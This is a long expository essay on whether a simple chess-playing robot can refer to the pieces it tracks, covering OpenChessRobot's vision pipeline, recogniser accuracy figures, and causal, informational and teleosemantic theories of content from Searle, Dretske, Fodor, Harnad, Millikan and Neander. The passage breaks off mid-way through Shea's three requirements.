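# Can a Simple Robot Refer to the Objects It Tracks?

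## A chess-playing robot and what it would be for it to refer

Aboutness, which philosophers also call intentionality, is being directed at something. A belief, a sentence or a diagram can be about a knight on a chessboard, but the knight itself, a piece of carved wood, is not about anything. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, trace the term to a Latin verb for pointing or aiming and note that there is little agreement on how to analyze it. Part of the disagreement concerns machines. A robot that plays chess on a real board has internal signals that change as the pieces move. We naturally say that one of these signals stands for the white knight, but philosophers disagree about whether that is literally true. Some think a reliable connection between signal and piece makes it true. Others also require a history of selection or learning, goals of the robot's own, or consciousness,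 and still others think the answer depends on how we explain what the robot does.

### From the camera to the arm

A group at Delft University of Technology built OpenChessRobot for research on how people and robots interact. The robot has a jointed arm, a camera on the arm's hand, and a desktop computer. *An open-source reproducible chess robot for human-robot interaction research* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2025) describes the design in enough detail to follow a single signal all the way through the robot. The example here is the white knight that starts on g1 in a game where the robot plays White.

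Before play begins, the arm holds the camera above the board. The program uses four printed markers to locate the board and compute the position in space of each of the 64 squares. The arm then lowers the camera to view the board at an angle, because the pieces are hard to tell apart from straight above, and the camera takes a picture. The program cuts this picture into 64 smaller ones, one for each square.

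Two neural networks, which are programs whose numerical settings come from training on examples, process the small pictures. One network sorts the squares into empty and occupied. The other sorts the occupied squares into twelve classes, one for each of the six types of piece in each colour. Its output for g1 is "white knight". The program then writes the whole position as a line of text in Forsyth–Edwards Notation, a standard code in which a capital N stands for a white knight and digits stand for runs of empty squares.

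The robot then makes two checks. If the position breaks the rules of chess, for instance because it has no king, the robot takes another picture, from a slightly different angle if necessary. If the position is possible but no legal move leads to it from the previous one, the robot stops and waits for a human operator to correct it.

The line of text goes to Stockfish 15, a chess engine that searches possible continuations and scores them. The engine never receives the picture. If it chooses to move the knight from g1 to f3, the arm's software gets the string g1f310000. The first four characters name the two squares, the 1 means that the arm must lift the piece over others, and the four zeros mean that the move is not a capture, castling, an en passant capture or a promotion. The software looks up the physical positions of g1 and f3 and plans a path, and the gripper closes around the base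 of the piece and moves it to f3. In the next picture, the label for a white knight should appear on f3.

### How often the labels are right

Zhang and colleagues tested the complete robot in one game against a person who also took moves from Stockfish. The game was drawn after 97 moves, 49 of them the robot's. The robot took 7.33 seconds on average to carry out a move, and it usually detected the opponent's move within a second. After retraining, the network that distinguishes empty squares from occupied ones made no errors on pictures from two replayed grandmaster games. A single game is weak evidence of how often such a system goes wrong, but there are better figures for the recogniser that the Delft group adapted.

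That recogniser comes from *Determining Chess Game State From an Image* (Wölflein and Arandjelović, 2021), and Zhang and colleagues quote its accuracy as 99.8% per square. A position is right only if all 64 squares are right. If errors were independent, the chance of that would be 0.998 to the power 64, or about 0.88, so roughly one board in eight would contain a mistake.

Wölflein and Arandjelović report 99.77% accuracy per square on 342 computer-rendered images. The same arithmetic predicts that their program would read 86% of boards without error, but it read 93.86%. One image almost certainly explains the gap. An error rate of 0.23% comes to about 50 wrong squares over the whole test. Twenty of the 21 misread boards had exactly one wrong square, so the other thirty or so were all on one board. The program also misplaced the corners of the board in exactly one image, probably the same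 one. Without that image, the arithmetic predicts 94%, which matches the measured result.

Real photographs are harder. For *End-to-End Chess Recognition*, Masouris and van Gemert (2023) collected ChessReD, a set of 10,800 smartphone pictures of a physical board taken from many angles. The 2021 recogniser located the board in 34.38% of the test pictures and got 2.3% of the positions right, while their own network got 15.26% right. Later systems do much better on the same collection. Abeykoon, Kasundra and colleagues (2025), in *CVChess*, reached 63.96%, though their program failed to find the board in about a sixth of the images. *ChessSight detector v0.2.0*, by a developer known as tchauffi, reports 71.24% on a smaller test set for a system trained only on rendered images. Govind and Arandjelović (2026), in *Chess Position Recognition using Faster R-CNN*, used the rendered images from 2021.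 Their system was less accurate on them than the older program, but it also works out which side of the board is White's, which the older program needs as input.

| Recogniser | Test images | Squares right | Boards right if errors were independent | Boards right as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wölflein and Arandjelović | 342 rendered | 99.77% | 86% | 93.86% |
| Govind and Arandjelović | 342 rendered | 99.57% | 76% | 76.61% |
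| Masouris and van Gemert | 2,129 photographs | 94.69% | 3% | 15.26% |
| Abeykoon and colleagues | 1,790 photographs | 98.93% | 50% | 63.96% |
| tchauffi | 306 photographs | 99.32% | 65% | 71.24% |

On photographs, errors cluster because a steep angle or a shadow makes many squares hard to read at once. An unfamiliar set of pieces causes even more errors. When Abeykoon and colleagues photographed a different board, the share of squares their system read correctly fell to 65.17%.

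### Content, vehicle and error

The label on g1 can illustrate the other terms. Its *content* is what it represents, which determines when the label is correct. If the content is that a white knight stands on g1, the label is correct when a white knight stands there and incorrect when the square is empty or holds a bishop. *Reference* is the relation between a state or sign and the thing or kind of thing it picks out, here the kind "white knight". Whether a label can also pick out one individual piece is a further question. The *vehicle* is the physical state that carries the content. In OpenChessRobot, the vehicle is first a pattern of activity in the network and then the stored letter N, while the content stays the same. Unlike the content, a vehicle has a location in the hardware and uses energy.

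*Misrepresentation* occurs when a state's content does not fit the world. In the 2021 test, the network that names the pieces made three errors, two of which confused a knight with a bishop. Govind and Arandjelović's detector made a stranger kind of error. It often labelled the head of a bishop, king or queen as a pawn, so the final position included an extra pawn that was not on the board. Dennett and Haugeland count it among the peculiarities of aboutness that a state can be about something that does not exist. People have believed in Poseidon, for example, although nobody can sit next to a person who does not exist. A label can apparently be about a nonexistent pawn in the same way.

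Aboutness also depends on how one describes the object. Suppose the knight on g1 is also the only piece with a chipped ear. When the arm moves the knight, it moves the chipped piece, whatever anyone thinks about it. But it does not follow that any state in the robot represents the piece as chipped.

The last distinction is between *original* and *derived* aboutness. A printed chess diagram is about a position only because people make and read diagrams in a certain way. Its aboutness is derived, meaning that it comes from other states that already have aboutness. Original aboutness doesn't come from anything else, and the usual examples are human beliefs and perceptions. Dennett and Haugeland use a chess computer to present the common view of machines, which is that some of the computer's states represent the current position, but only derivatively, because the computer is our tool. They call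 this a persuasive theme and not really an argument, and they think it more promising to deny that human mental representations are original in any special sense.

Hardly anyone would dispute that OpenChessRobot's labels have derived aboutness, since engineers chose and named the twelve classes. The dispute is over whether a state of such a robot could be about a knight without getting that aboutness from the robot's makers and users.

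### Why correlation seems too little

Many things correlate with something else without being about anything in the sense that allows for error. This is a problem for the simplest proposal, that the label is about knights because it occurs when knights are present. The number of rings in a tree trunk, for example, correlates with the tree's age. In an unusual year a tree may grow two rings, and a forester who counts them will get the age wrong. The mistake is the forester's and not the rings', because nothing makes one ring per year a standard that the rings have to meet.

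A bishop lit from the side might regularly set off the robot's knight label. The label would then correlate better with "knight or side-lit bishop" than with "knight". If correlation alone determined the label's content, it would mean "knight or side-lit bishop" and would be correct every time. Any other error could be turned into a success in the same way, so every recogniser in the table would score 100%. The published percentages are lower only because the researchers know which pieces are on the board and count a label as wrong when it differs. The percentages therefore measure how well the labels meet the researchers' standard, but cannot show that the robot itself supplies one.

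Dennett and Haugeland make the point with a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a certain state, and so do some metal slugs. Accepting a slug is a mistake, they argue, because of the shared intention of the people who designed, own and use the machine. If someone moves the machine to Panama to accept a local coin struck from the same stock, accepting an American quarter becomes a mistake, even though the mechanism hasn't changed.

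Correlation also allows too many objects to count as the referent. The knight label correlates with the piece on g1, but also with a pattern of light on the camera's sensor and with the cropped image of that square. The stored position also goes beyond the picture, since Forsyth–Edwards Notation records whose turn it is and which side may still castle. As Govind and Arandjelović observe, a single image does not generally reveal either. The right to castle depends on whether the king and rook have moved earlier in the game, so a state that represents it would be about something the board does not show.

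Aboutness could still be a kind of correlation or causal connection, but a defender of this idea has to say which correlations count and why the bishop's effect on the knight label does not.

### Four versions of the robot

OpenChessRobot combines features that the rival views treat differently, so it helps to separate those features in four simplified robots. Suppose the robots play about equally well and can all reach the same verdict on a picture of g1.

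In the **hand-coded robot**, programmers wrote the rules that turn pixels into piece labels. The 2011 chess robot that Matuszek, Mayton and colleagues describe in *Gambit* comes fairly close to this. It finds occupied squares by grouping the points that a depth camera registers above the board, and it sorts the pieces by colour. It needs to start from a known position, and it keeps track of which piece is a knight by following the moves from there. Masouris and van Gemert point out that robots using this method do not detect when someone swaps two pieces of the same colour.

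The **label-trained robot** has a network that learned from photographs labelled by people. Its makers then froze the network's settings. OpenChessRobot is mostly of this type, although much of its training material was rendered images, with labels that a computer generated from 5,000 positions in Bobby Fischer's games. The makers choose the classes and the examples, but not which features of a knight's shape the network relies on.

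The **reward-trained robot** learned to see and to move in a single process, without labels. Training adjusted the whole system according to whether it succeeded with real pieces, for instance by getting the right piece onto the right square. Any internal state that correlates with knights arose because it helped the arm succeed, and engineers would have to discover that state afterwards.

The last case is the **duplicate robot**, which came together by accident but is physically identical to a trained robot. It would make the same moves, but it has no makers, no training and no past. If its knight label is about knights, neither an engineer's intention nor a history of learning can be the reason.

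### What an answer has to explain

Whether any of these robots refers to a knight is a different question from whether it understands chess. If Stockfish were replaced with a program that picks legal moves at random, the robot would play terribly, but its labels would be as accurate as before. Stockfish on a computer without a camera plays superbly, though it has no contact with any wooden piece. What a robot says is also weak evidence about whether it refers to the pieces. OpenChessRobot can explain its moves aloud, but a separate language model, GPT-4, composes the explanations from the engine's analysis, and removing it would leave the path from camera to arm intact.

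Consciousness is also a separate matter, at least to begin with. Some philosophers hold that only a conscious being can have original aboutness, but this claim needs an argument because it is not part of the definition of aboutness.

An account of what the knight label is about has to explain what makes the label wrong when a bishop triggers it. For the reward-trained and duplicate robots, it has to do this without an engineer's list of correct answers. If the label is about the piece, the account also has to explain why it isn't about the light on the sensor or the cut-out picture, since both correlate with the label as well as the piece does.

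An account of reference must also explain what we add when we call the label a representation. We could already predict every movement of the arm from a complete description of the circuits. Yet when OpenChessRobot halts over an impossible position, the operator who has to correct it needs to know that the program has labelled a bishop as a knight, and a list of the network's numerical values would help little. The rival views disagree about whether calling the label a representation describes a fact about the robot or is only convenient for the person who has to fix it.

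## The view that a causal link to the pieces is enough

The simplest theory of aboutness is that the knight label is about knights because knights regularly cause it. Brook and Stainton (1997), in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, discuss a family of such theories under the name information-theoretic semantics. On these theories, content consists only of causal or lawlike relations between words, or brain states, and the world. A robot could then refer to a knight without feelings, purposes or a past, as long as it had a suitable connection to knights. In the 1980s the American philosophers Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor tried to say which connections are suitable. By then John Searle had argued that no such connection would help a robot refer to anything.

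### A man inside the robot

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines himself in a locked room with stacks of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a rule book in English. The rules pair Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols by shape alone. People outside pass in more symbols, he looks up which ones to pass back, and with practice his replies become indistinguishable from a native speaker's. The people outside take the exchange to be questions and answers about a story, but Searle understands none of it. A computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so he concludes that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding or aboutness.

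The argument applies equally to chess. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Alan Turing wrote a chess program in the 1940s for a "paper machine", a person who follows written instructions. That person could write strings such as N-QB7 without knowing they were moves in a game. Stockfish on a computer without a camera seems to lack that knowledge too.

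The *robot reply* is that the Chinese room lacks a connection to things outside it, and that putting the computer in a robot with a camera and motors would link its symbols to the things they stand for. In *John Searle's Chinese Room Argument*, Anderson (2005) describes a desktop computer that writes eloquently about pigs. If someone laid a pig on its keyboard, the computer would know nothing about it. In a robot, light from the pig enters the camera, the camera's signal reaches the processor, and the robot says that it sees a pig. OpenChessRobot has a similar causal chain from the wooden knight to the stored letter N, and another from the letter through the arm to the knight.

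Searle answers by putting himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out drive the motors, but he doesn't know this. In OpenChessRobot he would receive 64 lists of numbers, multiply and add as the rule book directed, and eventually send out g1f310000. He would not know that the numbers came from pictures or that a knight had moved. Searle also points out that defenders of the robot reply give up the claim he set out to attack, that manipulating symbols is sufficient, because they also require causal relations with the outside world.

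Defenders of the causal view can accept that last point. Fodor replied on their behalf in *Searle on what only brains can do* (1980). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, he agreed that running the same program as a brain is not enough for having beliefs, but thought that the right causal connections to the world might supply what is missing. He argued that a connection running through a man in the robot's head is not one of the right ones, and that Searle had wrongly inferred from its failure that every connection would fail. Fodor admitted that nobody yet knew which connections were the right ones.

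He later argued instead, in an exchange published in 1991, that in a real computer one symbol must directly cause the next, so a man who looks up rules and acts on them is not running the program. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate criticism he had received. The earlier reply seems stronger because it doesn't depend on a disputed definition of running a program.

The man's ignorance would also settle the matter only if the thing that processes a state had to know what the state is about. That requirement is doubtful, since no single neuron knows what its owner is thinking about. The philosopher Margaret Boden, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites, objected that people, not brains, understand English, so Searle was looking for understanding in the wrong place.

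Hilary Putnam gave independent support to the idea that causal links matter. He argued in 1981 that a brain kept alive in a vat, with a computer feeding it a virtual world, could not refer to brains or vats, because nothing would connect its words to them. But this shows at most that reference requires a causal link. The theorists in this section need the stronger claim that the right link is enough, so they have to say which link that is.

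### Information in Dretske's sense

Dretske proposed an answer in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). He started from the mathematical theory of communication that Claude Shannon had published in 1948. Shannon measured how much a signal reduces uncertainty. His unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty that the answer to a yes-or-no question removes when both answers are equally likely. The measure gives an amount of information but not what the information is about, and Dretske added a definition to cover that. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* if and only if two conditions hold:

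- the probability that *s* is *F*, given *r* and what the receiver already knows about the possibilities, is 1;
- the probability that *s* is *F*, given that background knowledge alone, is less than 1.

Here *s* could be the piece on a certain square, *F* the property of being a knight, and *r* the robot's label.

Suppose that the piece is equally likely to be a knight or a bishop, and that the network names it correctly 95% of the time in either case. Before the label appears, the uncertainty is exactly 1 bit. After the label "knight" appears, the probability of a knight is 0.95 and that of a bishop is 0.05. The remaining uncertainty is

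−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits.

The label therefore supplies about 0.71 bits of information about the piece. But it does not carry the information that the piece is a knight, because Dretske's definition requires a probability of 1 and the probability here is 0.95.

The figure of 0.71 bits also doesn't determine what the label means. If an engineer swapped the two names in the program, the network would be wrong 95% of the time, but its output would still supply 0.71 bits, because anyone who knew about the swap could undo it. A fixed error rate doesn't determine how far to trust a label either. If only one piece in ten were a knight, the original network would correctly label 9.5 knights in every 100 pieces and would also call 4.5 bishops knights, so only 68% of its "knight" labels would be correct.

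One of Dretske's reasons for setting such a high standard, a probability of exactly 1, was that information should survive copying. If the label carries the information that a knight is present, and a stored letter carries the information that the label occurred, then the letter should carry the information that a knight is present. A threshold of 0.95 would not guarantee this, because if each of the two stages is right 95% of the time, the final output would be right only 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²).

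Another reason is that separate pieces of information should add up. If a recogniser is 99.8% accurate on each square and its errors are independent, it would pass a threshold of 0.95 on every square but fail it on the whole board. By that threshold, the robot would have the information about what stands on each square but not about the position.

One objection is that no real recogniser achieves a probability of 1. Dretske replied that we calculate the probability against a background of stable conditions, which he called the channel. If a laboratory keeps the same lamp over the same board and no bishop ever stands in shadow, the knight label might meet the condition there but not in a café. This keeps the definition usable, but someone then has to say which conditions belong to the channel, and a broad enough choice would let almost any signal qualify. Testing also cannot establish that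 the probability is 1, because a thousand pictures without an error are still compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with an error rate of about 0.3%.

More importantly for the robot, the definition also implies that information in Dretske's sense cannot be false. A label that carries the information that a knight is on g1 can occur only if one is there. Information alone therefore cannot explain how a label could misrepresent.

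### Knight, or badly lit bishop

The badly lit bishop is a problem here too, as it was for plain correlation. If only knights and badly lit bishops trigger the knight label, then the probability that the piece is one or the other, given the label, is exactly 1. By Dretske's definition, the label carries the information "knight or badly lit bishop" and not the information "knight". If that information were the label's content, applying the label to a badly lit bishop would not be an error.

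Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*, because a disjunction is a statement that joins alternatives with "or". Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, give the example of a horse in poor light causing the brain state that dogs normally cause. They raise the problem against researchers who compare the internal states of different AI models and conclude that the models are coming to represent the same reality. Such comparisons show that two models arrange the same inputs in similar ways, but they don't show what any one state represents or when it would be in error.

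Dretske's solution in 1981 was to separate learning from later use. While a learner is acquiring the concept of a knight, a teacher makes sure that only knights set off the new internal state. During that period the state carries the information that a knight is present, which gives the state its content. If a bishop sets it off later, the learner misrepresents the bishop as a knight. The label-trained robot fits this account unusually well because its training ended on a definite day, when its makers froze the network.

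Fodor objected that it also matters what would have happened during the lessons. If someone had shown the learner a badly lit bishop in the middle of training, the bishop would have set off the state even then. On this objection, the state was responding to "knight or badly lit bishop" all along, and the teacher never presented the case that would have revealed it. The objection is strong against the robot, because a network that has learned to detect knights and one that has learned to detect knights or badly lit bishops could respond in the same way to every training photograph if none showed a badly lit bishop. One could add photographs of badly lit bishops, but the set would always leave out other possible confusions. Dretske himself later turned to a different solution, on which content depends on what a state has the function of indicating.

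### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor wanted to solve the problem without appealing to lessons or functions. His proposal, which he set out in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and developed in *A Theory of Content* (1990), rests on the idea that mistakes depend on correct uses in a way that correct uses do not depend on mistakes. In a simplified form, a state means "knight" if:

- it is a law that knights cause the state;
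- whenever things other than knights cause it, they do so only because knights do, while knights would still cause it even if those other things did not.

Fodor called the second condition *asymmetric dependence*. We can apply it to the badly lit bishop by imagining that we break each link in turn. If we altered the network so that knights no longer triggered the label, badly lit bishops would presumably stop triggering it too, because they triggered it only by looking like knights to the network. If we instead added training pictures until bishops no longer triggered the label, knights would still trigger it. The bishop's link depends on the knight's link and not the other way round, so the label means "knight" and the robot is wrong about the bishop.

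The toy horse is a harder case. A child puts a small plastic horse on g1, and the robot labels it a white knight because it resembles one. This label could be correct, despite the similarity to the earlier mistakes. A piece is a knight because of its role in the game, not its shape. If players have lost a knight and agree to use a toy horse instead, the toy is a knight. They could also agree to use a bottle cap, which the network would not recognise.

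If manufacturers started making knights as plain discs, the network would still respond to horse heads and would ignore the new knights. So the link between knights and the label seems to depend on the link between horse heads and the label, not the reverse. The label would then mean something like "horse-headed piece" by Fodor's own test, and the robot would be right about the toy even if nobody was using it as a knight. Applying the label to the bishop would still be an error, because a bishop has no horse's head.

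A defender of Fodor could reply that the manufacturers have changed the knights, whereas the test is about changes to the link between the label and knights as they actually are. That reply might restore "knight" as the content, but the result then depends on which imagined changes we allow, and the robot's wiring does not determine that.

### Whether the dependence can carry the weight

The test assumes that the network mistakes bishops for knights because they share some feature, but a trained network might detect real knights by the outline of the ear and respond to shadowed bishops through some unrelated quirk in its settings. An engineer could then remove its response to knights and leave its response to bishops intact. Neither response would depend on the other, so the theory would no longer count the response to bishops as an error. Fodor could accept this and say that we have to discover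 content by experiment. But then two networks with the same output for every picture might differ in what their labels mean, only because they would respond differently to retraining.

Faults are a more serious difficulty. Suppose a voltage spike in the computer sometimes produces the knight label whatever the camera sees. The spike would still produce the label even if knights no longer did, so its link to the label does not depend on the link between knights and the label. The theory then gives no reason to deny that the label means "knight or voltage spike". One could count only causes that reach the label by the normal route, through the camera. But "normal" here seems to mean the route by which the system is supposed to work, and the theory was meant to do without such a standard.

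Some philosophers suspect that the theory is circular. People who call a cow a horse on a dark night do so because they intend to use "horse" for horses. If that intention explains why the mistake depends on the correct use, then the dependence relies on meaning and cannot explain it. Fodor answered that he only needed to state a sufficient condition for content in terms that do not mention meaning, and did not have to explain why the condition holds. The objection is weaker against the robot than against people, because physical resemblance and the network's settings can explain, without any intention, why mistaking a bishop for a knight depends on responding correctly to knights.

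The theory may also count too many things as representations, including tree rings. Suppose that a tree grows an extra ring because a summer drought interrupts its growth much as winter does. If winters left no rings, such droughts presumably wouldn't either, but winters could still leave rings even if droughts did not. By the theory's test, each ring therefore represents a winter and the extra ring is an error. Yet the only mistake seems to be made by a forester who takes the extra ring as a sign of another winter.

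Searle pressed a similar point against the computer scientist John McCarthy, who had written that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle held that the study of the mind starts from the fact that humans have beliefs and thermostats do not, and that any theory that denies this is false. This objection is too quick, because the knight label could be about a knight without being a belief. A defender can also require the state to be part of a more organised system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes what the philosopher Georges Rey calls a "modest mind", a system that perceives, draws inferences, uses language, and makes decisions based on its goals and on how it represents the world. Neither a tree nor a thermostat would qualify. But if aboutness requires a modest mind, a causal link is not enough by itself.

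### Harnad's demand for a learned skill

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad agrees with Searle that computation alone cannot give symbols meaning, but he thinks a robot could supply part of what is missing. In 1990 he named the *symbol grounding problem*, the question of how symbols can connect to the things they stand for without an outside interpreter. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary can look up word after word without learning what any of them means.

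In *Vector Grounding?*, a GPT-4-era blog post, Harnad calls a word directly grounded for a person who can recognise and manipulate the things it refers to, as "apple" is for someone who can pick out apples and handle them. Most words don't need direct grounding. Harnad reports that he and his colleagues found that about 1,000 grounded words would be enough to define all the others in a dictionary. Similarly, a robot that could sort and handle knights and bishops might learn the term "minor piece" from a definition, since it covers just those two kinds. But some words have to be grounded by a skill, because otherwise every definition would lead only to more definitions.

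Harnad demands more than Dretske or Fodor do. A camera bolted above a board could meet their conditions without ever touching a piece. Harnad requires that the robot be able to do things with the pieces, and in *Vector Grounding?* he has in mind a robot that *learns* to recognise and handle things and acts on its own.

He also demands a great deal of the system as a whole. He distinguishes three versions of Turing's test, in which a machine passes if people cannot tell its performance from a human's. T2 covers only exchanges in words, T3 adds everything a human body can do with the objects those words refer to, and T4 adds the inner workings of the brain. He argues that a text-only language model produces words that are grounded for its readers but not for the model, and that more text would not change this. A robot that acted on its own and approached T3 "would have a shot at it".

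Harnad wrote this partly in answer to the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière. They argue that some language models, especially those adjusted using people's ratings of their answers, already stand in the right causal and historical relations to the world, and that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. Harnad replies that the relation that matters is the ability to recognise and manipulate the things themselves. They disagree partly about what grounding is, since Mollo and Millière ask what connects a model's internal states to the world and Harnad asks what the system can do.

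His answer to the man in the robot relies on the sensors. In the original room, Searle could memorise the rule book and so become the whole system. In a robot he could not do this just by following rules, because a camera turns light into signals, and that is a physical process, not symbol manipulation. Searle (1993) rejected this answer in *The Failures of Computationalism*, writing that "what goes for the room goes for the robot." He also argued that the word "grounding" is unnecessary if it means the same as "content" and irrelevant if it means something else.

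In a response printed with Searle's paper, Harnad conceded part of this. He argued that a robot that interacts causally with objects does more than shuffle symbols, since its actions fully match our interpretation of its states. But he left open whether those states have meaning of their own or only a stronger form of the meaning we give them, and he held that only conscious minds have meaning of their own. Grounding in Harnad's sense is therefore a condition he expects a machine with original aboutness to meet, not a rival theory of original aboutness.

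### Verdicts on the hand-coded, label-trained and reward-trained robots

If the hand-coded robot works like Gambit, it identifies a knight by following the moves and never looks at its shape. As long as nobody swaps two pieces, its record can still carry the information, in Dretske's sense, that the piece on f3 is a knight. But the robot has had no lessons, so Dretske's 1981 account of error does not apply to it. Under Fodor's test, the robot's label seems to depend on where a piece started and not on what it is, because the robot would call bishops knights if they began the game on the knights' squares. The label would mean something like "piece that began on b1 or g1". A different hand-coded robot, with rules for detecting a horse's head, would get the same verdict as a trained network that detects one. For Harnad, both hand-coded robots would lack the learned skill.

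Dretske's account suits the label-trained robot best, because people chose examples of knights for it and then ended the training. The fit is still imperfect, since a network that makes occasional mistakes during training never reaches the probability of 1 that Dretske requires, and Fodor's objection about the untried bishop remains. On Fodor's own theory, the training only explains how the network got its present settings. The names that people attached to the photographs don't determine the content either, so it would stay the same if an engineer replaced the word "knight" in the program with a meaningless code. The robot would meet half of Harnad's requirements, because its network learned to recognise the pieces, but in a robot like OpenChessRobot programmers wrote the instructions for handling them.

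Engineers who searched the reward-trained robot's network for a state that correlates with knights might find many. Landau and Keren cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues (2026) that the number of possible chance correlations between a model's internal activity and outside properties grows as models get larger. A state that correlates with knights may also correlate with a certain height or a certain way of gripping. If these properties always occurred together, the state would carry information about all of them on Dretske's account. Under Fodor's theory, the engineers would have to separate the properties, for example by offering the robot a tall pawn and a short knight, and then see which responses survived when they removed the others. If the state tracked height, it would be about tall pieces, not knights.

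The reward-trained robot comes closest to what Harnad asks for, because it learned to recognise and move the pieces as a single skill. Its symbol for "knight" could count as directly grounded by his criterion for single words. But a machine that can handle only twelve kinds of chess piece is very far from T3, and Harnad would not conclude that the symbol means anything to the robot.

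## The view that selection or learning fixes what a state is about

Fodor's test could not rule out that the knight label means "knight or voltage spike", because it includes no standard for how the label is supposed to arise. Biologists routinely use such standards when they say that a heart that stops pumping has failed, because pumping is its function. *Teleosemantics* is the family of theories that use biological functions of this kind to explain what a representation is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* surveys the main versions, which philosophers have developed since the 1980s. If one of them works for machines, the robot's knight label could be wrong when applied to a bishop, even if no engineer kept a list of correct answers.

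### What the frog's signal is for

When a small, dark thing moves past a frog, the frog's visual system produces a signal that makes it flick out its tongue. Enough of these things are edible to keep the frog fed, but it will also snap at a black pellet that someone rolls past. If the signal meant whatever causes it, it would mean "fly or pellet" and the frog would never be wrong.

Teleosemanticists ask why frogs have this signal. Most of them define the *function* of a thing as the effect for which selection favoured earlier things of the same type. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only pumping is a function, because it is what helped animals with hearts survive. A thing keeps its function even when it cannot perform it. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin, which is why we call it damaged. Saying that it is "supposed to" secrete melatonin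 states a fact about the history of such glands and does not imply that anyone intended it to. Functions can also be lost. Penguins' ancestors had forelimbs for flying, but penguins' flippers are not for flying, so some philosophers count only recent selection.

The frog's signal persisted because the tongue often came back with food. Pellets played no part in that, so they don't become part of the signal's content however often they cause it, and snapping at one can be a mistake. When a voltage spike sets off the knight label, the label is mistaken for the same reason, as long as spikes played no part in how the label came to exist. The view also sensibly implies that an extra tree ring is not an error. Rings correlate with years, but trees did not come to have rings because the rings marked years, and no part of a tree uses them to count.

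The signal doesn't have to be reliable either, whereas Dretske's 1981 definition of information required a probability of 1. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. A needless dive wastes a little energy, but a missed warning can be fatal, so the habit can help beavers survive even if many slaps are false alarms. In the American philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory, a slap means danger as long as slaps coincided with danger often enough in the past to make diving worthwhile. The theory could also accommodate a chess recogniser that is right on 95% of squares.

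### Frog food, or something small and dark

Whether the signal misrepresents the pellet depends on what the signal is about, and Millikan and Karen Neander, another leading teleosemanticist, disagree about that.

Millikan holds that every representation stands between a *producer*, which makes it, and a *consumer*, which uses it. Selection or learning must have fitted the two to work together. In the frog, the visual system is the producer and the mechanism that aims and fires the tongue is the consumer. Millikan derives the signal's content from the consumer's function, which is to get food into the frog. She looks at the past occasions when the consumer succeeded in the way that led to its preservation, and asks what had to be true for the signal to be useful. There had to be food in front of the frog, so the signal means "frog food here, now" and is false when the frog snaps at an inedible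 pellet.

Her theory also explains how a small set of signals can have many contents. A honey bee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and a rule relates the length and direction of its run to the distance and direction of the flowers. Other bees find nectar only if the dance and the flowers match under this rule, so the rule fixes what each dance means. Similarly, a capital N in the place for g1 in the robot's line of text corresponds to a white knight on g1, and moving the N within the line changes which square it is about.

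One objection to Millikan's theory is that the frog also needed oxygen and gravity to catch flies, so the signal should be about them too. Several of Millikan's readers reply on her behalf that oxygen is there whether or not the signal occurs, and only conditions specific to the signal belong to its content. A harder case is a fly with an infection, which would have harmed the frog's ancestors. Neander argued that on Millikan's theory the signal ought to mean "food without an infection, with no crow nearby". Millikan answers that nothing reaching the frog's eye carries information about infections, so the eye cannot have the function of indicating them. This answer is not entirely convincing, because if most flies are healthy, a small dark shape is also a fairly good sign of healthy food.

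Paul Pietroski objected with a story about imaginary creatures, the kimu. A mutation makes them enjoy the sight of red, so they climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory, the state that red causes in a kimu means "no snorf here". Yet a kimu would walk into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag, and might not recognise a snorf if it saw one. Millikan accepts this conclusion, and argues that the properties a state represents need not be the ones that cause it.

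On Neander's theory, a perceptual state is about whatever the visual system has the function of responding to when it produces that state. Selection can only favour a sensitivity that some ancestor had, and no frog's eye has ever been sensitive to nutritional value. It is sensitive to size, darkness and movement, so the signal means "something small, dark and moving" and the frog is right about the pellet. A frog can still be wrong, since one with damage to a part of the brain called the thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own legs. Neander argues that her answer fits the way scientists explain the frog's vision, which begins with surface features. She adds a condition so that the state is not about the light that reaches the eye. The same problem arises over whether the knight label is about the piece or its image.

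Fodor thought that the disagreement exposed a flaw in the whole approach. If flies and small, dark, moving things always coincide in the frog's pond, then snapping at one was as useful as snapping at the other, and history gives no reason to prefer either description. Millikan and Neander can each choose between the descriptions, but their choices depend on a decision to look first at the signal's consumer, in Millikan's case, or its producer, in Neander's. Other philosophers have proposed "small, dark, moving frog food" and simply "a fly", and Daniel Dennett thinks that the content is indeterminate and that this does no harm. The damage to the approach seems limited, because Millikan and Neander agree that the signal has a content and that the frog is wrong about the experimenter's hand. They disagree about where error begins, which also makes a difference for the chess robot.

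### Shea's three requirements

The philosopher Nicholas Shea proposed a more flexible version in 2018. He drops the division into producer and consumer, because in many brains and networks the parts are too closely connected to separate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he looks for three features that usually occur together in systems that represent.

- **The system produces some outcome robustly**, in response to different inputs and in different conditions. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't qualify, but one that also responds to light does, barely.
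- **Something has stabilised that outcome.** This can be natural selection, individual learning, or a contribution to the system's own survival. Shea also accepts functions that come from design.
- **The system achieves the outcome through internal parts that bear a usable relation to the world.** A part may carry information about some feature of the environment, or the relations among several parts may mirror relations among things outside.

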